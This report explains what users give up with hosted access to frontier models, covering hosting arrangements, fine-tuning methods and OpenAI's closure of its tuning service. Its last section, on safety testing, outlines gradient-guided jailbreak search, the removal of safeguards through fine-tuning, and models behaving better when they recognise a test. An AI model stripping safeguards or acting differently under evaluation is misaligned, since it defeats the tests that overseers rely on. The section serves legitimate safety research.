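# What States and Developers Give Up by Using Hosted Frontier Models Instead of Holding the Weights

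## What hosted access is and which uses of a model need its weights

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released for anyone to download, has 405 billion of them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) estimates that loading them at their original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has the weights, the code that goes with them and enough hardware can run the model and change it.

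Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, mostly keep the weights to themselves. They offer hosted access, which means they run the model on their own servers or a cloud company's, and users send requests to it. A user holds the weights if they have a copy on hardware they control.

A person using a hosted model types a question into a web page, or a program sends it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The text goes to a data centre, where the provider's software may add its own instructions before splitting everything into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The server's graphics processors (GPUs) already hold the weights in memory. They combine the tokens with the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the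 text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The server then sends the user the reply but not the weights.

Specialists call this black-box access, because the user sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, a user can also see and change the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for an input) and the gradients (the values that training software uses to adjust each weight).

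Hosted access can make even a model's outward behavior hard to study. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a provider's content filters can distort a user's impression of how well the underlying model performs. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4's mathematical ability by researchers who could use only OpenAI's public web page. They could not find out which version of the model was answering or set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

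### The arrangements in order of control

Hosting comes in several forms, and a user who wants more control than a web page offers can often buy it. The forms differ in who has the weights, who can change the model and who can switch it off.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface (web page or API) | Provider | Provider | Provider |
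| Managed fine-tuning | Provider, including those of the tuned variant | Provider; the customer supplies data and chooses a few settings | Provider |
| Reserved throughput | Provider | Provider | Provider, within the terms of the contract |
| Single-customer installation | They sit on the customer's premises, sealed against the customer | Provider | Customer or provider |
| Air-gapped installation run for the customer | They sit on the customer's premises, sealed against the customer | Provider, by delivering a new version | Customer; the provider has no remote switch but controls replacements |
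| Copy that the user holds | User | User, within the licence | User |

In managed fine-tuning, the provider trains a variant of its model on the customer's examples and keeps the resulting weights. The customer cannot take the variant elsewhere, and its availability depends on the base model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, a tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the base model.

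A customer that buys reserved throughput pays for a set amount of processing, so that other customers' traffic does not crowd out its requests, but it uses the same model as everybody else. This can also help a little when a model is retired. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to negotiate this with the sales team and have no right to it. Hosted access can also stop abruptly, as it did when two Anthropic models were suspended in June 2026.

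In a single-customer installation, the weights are in the customer's building, but the customer does not control them. Google Cloud offers a version of Gemini, Google's family of models, that runs on one server on the customer's premises. The customer buys the server, a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and a Google technician installs the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are software environments that the server's owner cannot look into. The installation must continuously send Google proof over the internet that nobody has tampered with these machines. If this signal fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. A cut cable can therefore stop the model, and in principle Google can stop it by ending the exchange.

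The installation may also offer fewer models than the public service. Google's documentation for it lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to Google's lighter and faster line of models. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of the latest Flash models on newer NVIDIA hardware.

An air-gapped installation has no link to outside networks. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff bring in software by downloading it on a connected machine, carrying it across on a portable drive and checking that the files are intact. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, sells a similar system on a single server. Cirrascale's chief executive says in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off. Tampering disables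 the machine, which must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version, the customer either connects the server briefly to Google over a private line or accepts a replacement server.

These are a seller's statements about his own product. Cirrascale's server also closely resembles the one described in Google's documentation, which needs a constant connection. A buyer would benefit from a contract that states how long the server can run without a connection and who can restart it after a power cut.

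All three of these arrangements, from reserved throughput to the air-gapped server, are forms of dedicated instance, in which a provider sets aside capacity for one customer, who still cannot extract or alter the weights. Only the last row of the table covers users who hold a copy of the weights, which they can retrain, leave untouched for ten years or delete. Solaiman and colleagues add that a locally hosted model stays the same version and does not depend on any outside party. Someone who runs their copy on rented cloud servers is in a weaker position because the cloud company can end the rental, though the user can move the file to a competitor.

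### Two ways of holding the weights

The copy a user holds may be a model its developer published or a closed model its developer handed over under contract.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights online, and anyone may download and use them as the licence allows. Many of these developers do not publish the training data or code, which is why Miller and colleagues distinguish open-weight from open-source models. A buyer who starts with a hosted version of an open-weight model can download the same model later, which the user of a closed model cannot do.

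Developers sometimes deliver closed weights to another organization. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to install one of the company's models, with Microsoft's help, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes a Vox report that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases.

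Los Alamos has a closed model on its own machine, but that alone does not determine what the lab may do with it. A contract can let a recipient run a model but forbid it to retrain the model, study its internals or copy it to a second site. A state negotiating a transfer has to ask for each of these rights as well as the file. Without them, it is closer to having an air-gapped installation than to fully holding the weights.

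### Why providers prefer to host

Transfers like the one to Los Alamos are rare, and providers have several reasons to keep them rare. The first is the risk of theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists preventing model theft as an unsolved problem and notes that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure.

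Providers also withhold weights to limit misuse. A provider can watch for dangerous requests on its own servers and cut off the people who make them. Once a user has a copy of the weights, the provider can do neither, and it cannot recall the copy. Solaiman and colleagues report both points as standard arguments for keeping model components closed.

Some AI arms control proposals extend this reasoning to states. A government with weak computer security could lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, and nobody could then get them back. Hosted access would let that government use the model without guarding the weights. But that government would depend on a foreign company, and on the government with authority over that company, for as long as it used the model.

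Providers also have commercial reasons to limit access. Miller and colleagues attribute the narrowness of current APIs to worries about intellectual property, competition and revenue. In a negotiation, a provider may relax a commercial restriction for a large customer more readily than a safety restriction.

### Which uses need the weights

What a user gives up with hosted access depends on what they want to do with the model. The best available inventory is a study by Miller and colleagues, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in October 2025. They asked what researchers do with downloadable models that they could not do with closed ones.

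The review covered eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen. For each family, it included up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, 557 in all. It excluded papers that only mentioned or prompted a model, and recorded a use in the rest only where a passage in the paper supported it. That left 258 papers whose research needed the weights, or 242 without duplicates.

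For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models, all by prompting. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI models through the company's API, bringing the closed-model sample to 137.

The two sets yielded eight kinds of use. The shares below add up to more than 100% because many papers used models in more than one way.

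| Use | What it involves | Are weights necessary? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Sending inputs and studying outputs | No | Not counted |
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or field, usually with a small set of labelled examples | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Analysing weights, activations or architecture | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or less precise so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
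| Modification | Other changes to a model, for instance to its handling of long texts | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Further training on a large body of raw text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models or joining, say, a language model to an image model | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how a model runs on particular chips or devices | Yes | 1% |

Cases from the sample illustrate the less familiar uses. Researchers at NVIDIA compressed a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters (weights) to 8 billion, and the result beat other models of its size on common language tests. A group in Singapore found the layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models that mattered most for safety and edited them, which made the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. Another team combined a vision model with an open language model to build SkinGPT-4, a system that discusses photographs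 of skin diseases. Only three papers benchmarked hardware. One of them tested a compressed model on a laptop and a phone, which no hosted service allows because the model has to run on the device itself.

"Mostly" in the table marks the two uses for which some providers offer a restricted version. To decide whether a fine-tuning paper needed the weights, Miller and colleagues asked whether its authors could have done the same work through OpenAI's tuning service, which then capped training data and had few adjustable settings. The service has changed since, and OpenAI will accept no new tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. Providers can therefore expand or restrict what hosted access allows. Miller and colleagues say that a closed developer could in theory give access to much more of a model through an API than any does now.

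The percentages are shares of papers that already needed weights, so the 67% does not mean that two-thirds of all users need to fine-tune. They also do not measure how important each use is. Miller and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining may be rare in the sample because it takes data and computing power that most university groups lack. A ministry with a large archive in its own language would be in a different position.

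The sample also covers only published research from 2019 to 2024, most of it in computer science, and 87% of the papers that needed weights had at least one author at an educational institution. It leaves out companies and agencies that do not publish, as well as work on newer models.

The inventory has a larger gap for anyone buying on behalf of a state. Miller and colleagues define a use as a way to observe, change or interact with a model, which leaves out the conditions under which the model runs. A navy may need only to prompt a model, but on a ship with no connection. A hospital may need only summaries but be unable to send patient records abroad. Both would appear in the inventory as users who can do without the weights.

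The inventory is therefore a starting list, and a user should add their own operating conditions to it: response time, connection, data location, continuity and secrecy. The user should then list, for each task, what hosted access through the public interface would prevent, and check whether managed fine-tuning or a dedicated instance makes up for it.

The loss is recovered if a tuned variant or a dedicated instance lets the user do the task about as well as a copy of the weights would. It is partly recovered if the user can do only some of the task, or can do it only while the provider agrees. It is not recovered if neither arrangement helps. For example, a company that wants to shrink a closed model to fit on a phone cannot recover the loss, because a tuned variant stays on the provider's servers and a dedicated instance is a sealed copy that the company cannot alter. A company that only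 wants the model to summarise its public reports has no loss to recover, because it can do that with hosted access.

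## Adapting the model to one's own language, data and tasks

Fine-tuning was by far the most common use of weights in Miller and colleagues' sample. In 149 of the 174 papers that involved fine-tuning, researchers trained a model on new data. Some wanted models to know more Chinese characters. Others trained them on pairs of mathematical questions and answers, or on college-level science problems. A ministry that wants letters drafted in its own language and legal vocabulary has the same kind of need, as does a company whose engineers write code with in-house libraries.

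The methods range from a better-worded request to retraining the whole model.

| Method | What it changes | What the user supplies | Does the user need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and retrieval | Only the text sent to the model | Instructions, examples, documents | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Questions with model answers | Yes, unless the provider runs the training |
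| Low-rank adapters | Nothing in the original weights; they add small matrices beside them | Usually questions with model answers | Yes, unless the provider runs the training |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights, or an adapter | Tasks and a rule for scoring the answers | Yes, unless the provider runs the training |
| Continued pretraining | Most or all of the weights, sometimes the vocabulary too | A large body of raw text | Yes, with rare exceptions |
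| Distillation | The weights of a second, usually smaller model | Questions for the first model | Only to learn from the first model's internals |
| Merging | Blends the weights of several models | Models with the same structure | Yes |

Customers cannot access the weights on a dedicated instance, so they can use a method that changes the weights only if the provider is willing to do the training for them.

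### Prompting and retrieval

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to put instructions and a few worked examples in each request. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the next request has to include the instructions and examples again.

Retrieval-augmented generation adds passages from the user's own documents to each request. Software splits the archive into passages and typically converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with an incoming question, finds the passages whose numbers lie closest and includes them in the request. The model then uses those passages to answer. If a regulation changes, staff replace the document in the archive, and the next answer can reflect the change without retraining.

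Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which NVIDIA researchers compared retrieval with enlarging a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Retrieval improved Llama-2 models with both short and long windows, and combining it with a long window gave the best results. The researchers needed the model's weights to enlarge the window, but anyone can add retrieval to a hosted model.

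An office that adapts a model by sending 2,000 tokens of instructions with each of a million requests pays for two billion extra tokens, although some providers charge less for repeated text. A few pages of examples in the prompt also cannot teach a model a language it barely knows.

Customers lose nothing here by using a hosted model. They may even do better than someone with their own copy of a weaker model, because many of the strongest models are available only as hosted services.

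### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the user collects examples of requests and good answers to them. For each example, the training software runs the model and records the probability it gave to each correct token in the answer. The software takes the natural logarithm of each probability and reverses the sign, which gives about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%. The average of these values is called the loss. The software then uses the gradients to shift each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole set of examples several times.

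Fine-tuning works well for teaching form, such as a house style, a fixed layout or the sorting of letters into forty categories. It is less dependable for teaching facts. Miller and colleagues recount a study in which researchers tuned both GPT-3 and the open Llama-1 on made-up statements of the type "A is B". Neither model could reliably infer that B is A, so holding the weights did not help. A ministry that wants correct answers about its regulations should usually begin with retrieval and tune only if the form of the answers is still wrong.

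### Low-rank adapters

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, because the software has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each weight during training. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which many people who tune open models now use. It leaves the original weights alone. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and for a matrix W the method learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

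W′ = W + BA

in place of W. (Implementations usually also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.) If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. The smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers with four such matrices in the part of each layer that relates words to one another. Adapters for all of them come to about 16.8 million numbers, or 0.24% of the model's seven billion weights. They take up around 34 megabytes, against 14 gigabytes for the model.

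B starts out filled with zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. But calculating the gradients for B and A requires running the whole model forwards and backwards, which requires the original weights W. A customer without those weights therefore cannot train an adapter locally and send it to the provider.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compared the quality of adapters with that of full fine-tuning. Adapters did as well on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and in reinforcement learning, but worse when the training data exceeded what the adapter could store. An adapter is therefore probably enough for a clerical task, but a doubtful choice for teaching a model a new language.

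A provider can load one copy of its model and add a small adapter for each customer, which makes managed fine-tuning cheap to run. But an adapter is useless without the model it was trained on, so a contract that gives the customer ownership of "the fine-tuned weights" may deliver only a 34-megabyte file that the customer cannot run.

### What a managed service offers

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is the best documented. Miller and colleagues described it as it stood in June 2025 and chose it as their benchmark because it was more customisable than its competitors. A customer could choose among eight models and upload up to 512 megabytes of training data. The service offered supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer could adjust three settings: the number of examples processed before each change to the weights, the size of each change, and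 the number of passes through the data.

During training the customer could watch three figures. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the customer's examples, and the validation loss measures the same thing on examples held back from training. The token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training examples that the model predicts correctly. These figures are enough to catch the most common failure, in which the model memorises the examples. The sign is that the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, and the customer should then stop training earlier.

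Customers who fine-tune a hosted model have not been able to see which weights changed, look inside the model during training, or use their own training technique. A team that tuned GPT-3.5 to do better on the American bar exam reported that OpenAI's documentation and the functions of its API limited their ability to interpret what the settings did. These limits are an inconvenience for a company that only wants better answers, but they can rule out the method for a scientist who has to explain the result.

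OpenAI's 512-megabyte cap on training files rarely matters for teaching a model a task. English text takes about four bytes per token, so a file that size holds some 128 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books of 100,000 words. That is enough for 128,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. The teams that Miller and colleagues found using the service stayed well below that. The study of reversed facts used 3,600 examples, and another project used just over 50,000. OpenAI had halved the cap from one gigabyte while Miller and colleagues were working on their study, though customers could ask for more.

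Providers also limit tuning because it can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the customer does not intend it.

Customers of hosted models can still do some supervised fine-tuning and use adapters. For an ordinary task, a managed service can give results about as good as tuning a copy of the same model, but only on models the provider chooses, with the provider's techniques, and for as long as the provider keeps the service open. Users who want to develop new techniques cannot do so through such a service. For example, Stanford researchers introduced prefix-tuning in 2021 and tested it on GPT-2. It adapts a model to a task while leaving most of its parameters unchanged. Their paper has more than 4,000 citations, and they could not have done the work through a service with three settings.

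### Training on preferences and rewards

When nobody can write the ideal answer but people can tell a good answer from a bad one, a user can supply pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. The software then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the user supplies tasks and a grader, a program or another model that scores answers. The model attempts each task several times, the grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A tax office could use this method to train a model on assessments with a known correct amount, since a short program can check the final figure. But if the grader rewards only the right total, the model may learn to reach it with faulty reasoning.

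Through OpenAI's service, customers could do this only with a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Someone who holds weights can train any model they have with any scoring method. Miller and colleagues give the example of researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton, who found a simpler and cheaper way of training on preferences, which they could not have tried on a closed model. They applied it to two open models and claimed that one of the results was the strongest eight-billion-parameter model at the time.

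Some companies have made this kind of training central to their product. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, argues that a small elite now does more training than ever. He names Cursor and Cognition, which make AI tools for programmers. He says both run continuous reinforcement learning against their own production environments, with dedicated teams and their own GPU clusters.

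Customers of hosted models can do some of the reinforcement fine-tuning that holding the weights would allow if a provider offers it on a model they want. OpenAI's customers lost that option when the company shut down o4-mini, which it had scheduled for 23 October 2026.

### Continued pretraining for a language or field

A model that knows a language poorly needs far more text than a set of examples can provide. Continued pretraining trains the model on new raw text using the original training method, and updates most or all of the weights.

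Someone who holds the weights can also change the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which the software splits text. If the developer built that list mainly from English, a word in another language may break into many fragments. The model then needs more steps to write a sentence, the customer pays for more tokens, and a long document fills the context window sooner. The holder of the weights can add tokens for the language, which adds new weights to the model, and then train the model to use them. OpenAI's tuning service had no setting for this.

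In the sample that Miller and colleagues reviewed, one group trained GPT-2 on a large amount of Spanish text, and another trained Llama-2 on a large collection of Chinese instructions. Others adapted Llama-2 to medicine using articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines.

*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes how Kazuki Fujii and colleagues built Japan's Swallow models from Llama 2, which Meta had trained mostly on English. They added Japanese characters to its vocabulary and continued its training on Japanese web pages. The model's results on Japanese tasks kept improving as they added text, up to about 100 billion tokens, which is around 780 times what fits into OpenAI's 512-megabyte file. The number of tokens per file is less certain for Japanese, whose characters usually take three bytes each, but an error of a factor of two or three would still leave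 the training text hundreds of times larger than the file.

A language with few speakers may not have 128 million tokens of digitised text in total. Its government would reach other limits before the file size limit, because a managed service does not update the whole model or extend its vocabulary.

A government should also check whether it needs continued pretraining. Llama 2 was weak in Japanese, but the strongest models of 2026 handle the large national languages much better. It is most justified for small languages, dialects, old scripts and specialised fields whose documents never reached the public internet.

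A few arrangements with providers come closer to the adaptation that holding the weights allows. In November 2023 OpenAI announced its Custom Models program, in which a group of its researchers trains a model for one customer's field. By the following spring, OpenAI had met with dozens of customers. Each project is negotiated, and a buyer would have to ask whether OpenAI still offers the program and on which models.

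Amazon announced a more standardised version, Nova Forge, in December 2025. It gives customers access to checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, which are copies saved at different stages of training. A customer can choose an early checkpoint, mix its own data with data that Amazon has prepared, and continue the training on Amazon's cloud. Developers teach a model to follow instructions in the last stages of training, and adding large amounts of raw text after that can undo some of the teaching. A customer who starts from an early checkpoint can add the text first and finish the training afterwards.

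Ordinary managed fine-tuning does not let customers continue pretraining a model. A service like Nova Forge partly restores that ability, but only for the models of a company that sells such a service, and the customer still depends on that company to run the resulting model.

### Distillation and merging

Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a teacher model. The black-box form works with hosted access. The user sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and trains the student on them. Miller and colleagues describe a related project, UltraFeedback, which used GPT-4 to judge other models' answers, producing more than a million ratings and comments for use in training.

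White-box distillation uses the teacher's internal values as well as its text. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", a black-box student learns only that the teacher produced "Canberra", while a white-box student can learn that the teacher gave Canberra 92%, Sydney 5% and Melbourne 1%, so each example carries more information. Some APIs return the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which reduces this difference slightly, but none exposes the intermediate values that some techniques also copy.

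A hosted customer loses no technical ability to do black-box distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, but the contract may be an obstacle. Providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to develop competing models, and a national model project could fall under that rule. A state that wants to train a model this way should get written permission. White-box distillation remains unavailable to hosted customers because it requires access to the model's internal states.

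Merging combines the weights of models that share a structure, in the simplest case by averaging two models weight by weight. It needs very little computing power because it involves no training. One team in the sample tried three ways of merging a general model with one specialised in biology. After some supervised fine-tuning, the merged models performed about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular medical tests.

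Users who hold the weights can also connect different kinds of model. Researchers at Cairo University connected a model that had learned to recognise chest X-rays to a language model, to help radiologists write reports. A hosted customer can imitate this by having an image model describe the X-ray and sending the description to the language model, but the language model doesn't receive anything the description leaves out. A hosted customer cannot merge models, because merging requires the weights of every model involved.

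### OpenAI's withdrawal

For the methods that managed services do cover, the verdict assumes that the service continues. In 2026 OpenAI began to close its own, in three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train new ones.
- After 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to create a tuning job.

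A tuned model lasts only as long as its base model, which can be retired at short notice. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and its tunable GPT-4o models would shut down on 14 January 2027. Three months' notice is half the minimum that the company's policy normally sets for generally available models. A customer who trains a variant on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it, unless they can negotiate dedicated capacity.

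*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." A year earlier, in advice to businesses, it had compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

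Some practitioners agree with the company. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but costs too much, takes too long and carries too much risk compared with good prompts, tools and quality control. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for testing and instructing coding agents, so its readers are potential customers for an alternative to fine-tuning.

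Customers were less pleased. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one asked whether the money and computing time spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once the base model was withdrawn, and pointed out that there had already been few models to tune. Another expected six months' notice for GPT-4.1, but customers got half that. A third guessed that OpenAI was short of GPUs, which would also explain the decision, but offered no evidence.

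Others disputed the claim that prompting is enough. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters said that prompts and retrieval did not produce a consistent personality. Another had tuned OpenAI's smallest GPT-4.1 model to classify text quickly, and predicted that the suggested replacement would fail at the job without tuning. Only a handful of people made these complaints, and none published test results, but they are the kind of user for whom tuning makes most sense, with a narrow task, a fixed standard and a need for speed or consistency.

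### What other providers offer

Other companies offer managed fine-tuning despite OpenAI's exit. According to Sawers, business customers in May 2026 could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud AI platform, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies.

A buyer should ask each provider which models it lets customers tune, because these are often small or old. The first Claude model that Amazon opened to tuning, in 2024, was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its generation. Google, by contrast, let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, by 2025. OpenAI's customers were still tuning GPT-4.1 when the company was recommending GPT-5.5.

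Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, Azure, and has run a tuning service for them there. Microsoft sets its own separate dates for ending new training and ending use, so OpenAI's announcement does not determine what happens to Azure customers.

Mistral, a French developer, has also offered tuning. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so a customer who tunes one of these can repeat the work on a downloaded copy if the service ends.

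Access to checkpoints also varies. Google and OpenAI have both saved copies of a customer's model at intervals during tuning, so that the customer could return to an earlier one if the model had begun to memorise its examples. The customer could use these copies only on the provider's servers, and all of them were tuned versions of the finished model. Amazon's Nova Forge, by contrast, provides checkpoints from the original training.

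Companies that tune open-weight models can give the customer the tuned weights. Crusoe, an American cloud company, launched such a service in July 2026 (Help Net Security, *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, 2026). The customer chooses an open-weight model from a list, uploads data and starts the training, and Crusoe runs the hardware. The customer then receives the weights in a standard file format and can run them on Crusoe's servers or download them to use elsewhere. This description comes from the company's own announcement, but the arrangement is technically ordinary, since nobody has to keep the base model secret.

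A customer can keep a tuned model without running a data centre, but has to start from one whose weights are public, and that model may be weaker than the best hosted one.

### Whether a tuned smaller model still beats a prompted larger one

If OpenAI is right that prompting a frontier model now works well enough, losing the ability to tune models matters little. The evidence is mixed and quickly becomes outdated.

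Researchers at Ohio State University tuned several open models on a set of chemistry examples they had built. Miller and colleagues report that one of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models in early 2024, on many chemistry tasks. The result shows that good specialised data can make up for a gap in general ability, but not how large a gap it can cover today, because newer hosted models are much stronger.

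*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala et al., 2025) is a more recent comparison from ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office procedures. It compares a small tuned model with larger models that were only prompted, such as GPT-4o, on turning descriptions of a procedure into a workflow in a strict machine-readable format. A good prompt gave reasonable results, but tuning improved quality by about 10% on average. The task suited tuning because the format was rigid and the company had its own examples. Open-ended work, such as advising a minister on a new problem, has neither, so the stronger general model will usually do better.

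OpenAI bases its argument on GPT-5.5, and neither experiment used a model that capable. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the answer, because customers who send long prompts to its newest model buy more tokens, at a higher price, than those who send short requests to a small tuned model.

A buyer can test at modest cost whether a tuned open-weight model would do better on their own task. They would collect several hundred real cases with expert-approved answers, keep them out of all training, and run them through a prompted frontier model, the same model with retrieval, and the tuned open-weight model. The experts would mark the results without knowing which system produced them. With 400 cases and scores around 90%, chance alone typically produces differences of about two points, so a score of 93% against 90% is weak evidence that one system is better.

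The buyer should repeat the test when a new model comes out, because a prompted system improves whenever the provider releases a better model, while a tuned one stays the same until someone retrains it. The buyer should also keep the test cases and training examples in their own files, in a format not tied to one provider. If the provider closes a managed fine-tuning service, the buyer has only these files left from the project, and they are enough to tune an open-weight model.

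## Studying the model's internals and testing its safety

A buyer who tries a model on several hundred real cases learns how often it answers well, but some users also need to know how it reaches its answers, or whether it would behave differently outside a test. A regulator, for example, may want to find out whether a model that refuses to describe a nerve agent could still produce a recipe for one. Researchers answer such questions partly by looking inside the model, as they did in 27% of the weight-dependent papers in Miller and colleagues' sample.

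### What researchers do inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how a model turns its input into its output. Researchers work mostly with activations, and those who hold the weights can save any of them to a file while the model runs.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one piece of information in the activations, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. If the probe finds a pattern, the researcher can check what the pattern does by steering the model, which means adding numbers to the activations or subtracting them during a run and seeing whether the answer changes.

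Tracing a circuit means finding the parts of a model that together produce one behaviour. A researcher might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and then on "The Colosseum is in the city of", copy one activation from the second run into the first, and let the calculation continue. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carried information about where the landmark is. Repeating this for thousands of activations shows which parts of the model carry information from the question to the answer.

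Gradients help testers find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. Without changing the weights, testers use gradients to estimate how swapping each token in a prompt would change the probability that the reply begins with "Sure, here is". They try the most promising swaps and repeat. Without gradients, they have to guess, which takes many more attempts.

Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that a model normally withholds. The tester trains the model on a few dozen examples of answering instead of refusing. If the model then answers new questions correctly, the knowledge was already in the weights, because so few examples could not have taught it.

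Managed fine-tuning sometimes allows this last method. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Providers screen training files for harmful content to prevent this, which also stops honest testers.

### One experiment, step by step

Safety testers worry that models behave better when they recognise a test, a problem called evaluation awareness. Testers can ask the model whether a conversation looks like a test, but *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the question mentions testing, so it may create the suspicion they want to measure. A model's explanation of its own behaviour can also be wrong.

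Reading the activations avoids the question. In *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*, Nguyen trained linear probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The steps below follow the usual method for such a probe, and the prompt counts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

Llama 3.3 70B passes every token through 80 layers, and after each layer it holds a list of 8,192 numbers for that token. The researcher keeps the list for the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed everything before it. The probe combines this list, h, with its own list of weights, w, and a constant, b:

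s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

w·h means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding up the results. The second line turns the score s into a probability that the prompt is a test. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the 8,193 numbers in w and b to lower the same kind of loss that fine-tuning uses, but does not change the language model.

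Nobody knows beforehand which layer holds the clearest signal, so the researcher trains one probe per layer and compares them. The middle layers often work best, because the early ones mostly reflect individual words and the last ones mostly reflect the choice of the next token.

| Step | What the researcher does | Does a hosted interface allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes 1,000 prompts and labels each as test or real use | Yes |
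| 2 | Runs the prompts and saves the last token's activations at all 80 layers | No |
| 3 | Trains one probe per layer on 600 of the prompts | The arithmetic runs on a laptop, but has no data without step 2 |
| 4 | Picks the layer whose probe does best on another 200 prompts | Same as step 3 |
| 5 | Checks that probe on the last 200 prompts and on prompts from a different source | No, because the new prompts need activations too |
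| 6 | Subtracts the probe's direction from the activations during a run and compares the answers | No |

Checking the probe matters more than training it. With 8,192 numbers per prompt and only 600 prompts, a probe can almost always sort its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its score on new prompts is meaningful. The researcher should also train a simple classifier on the words alone. If that classifier does equally well, the probe may have learned only that tests contain more multiple-choice questions.

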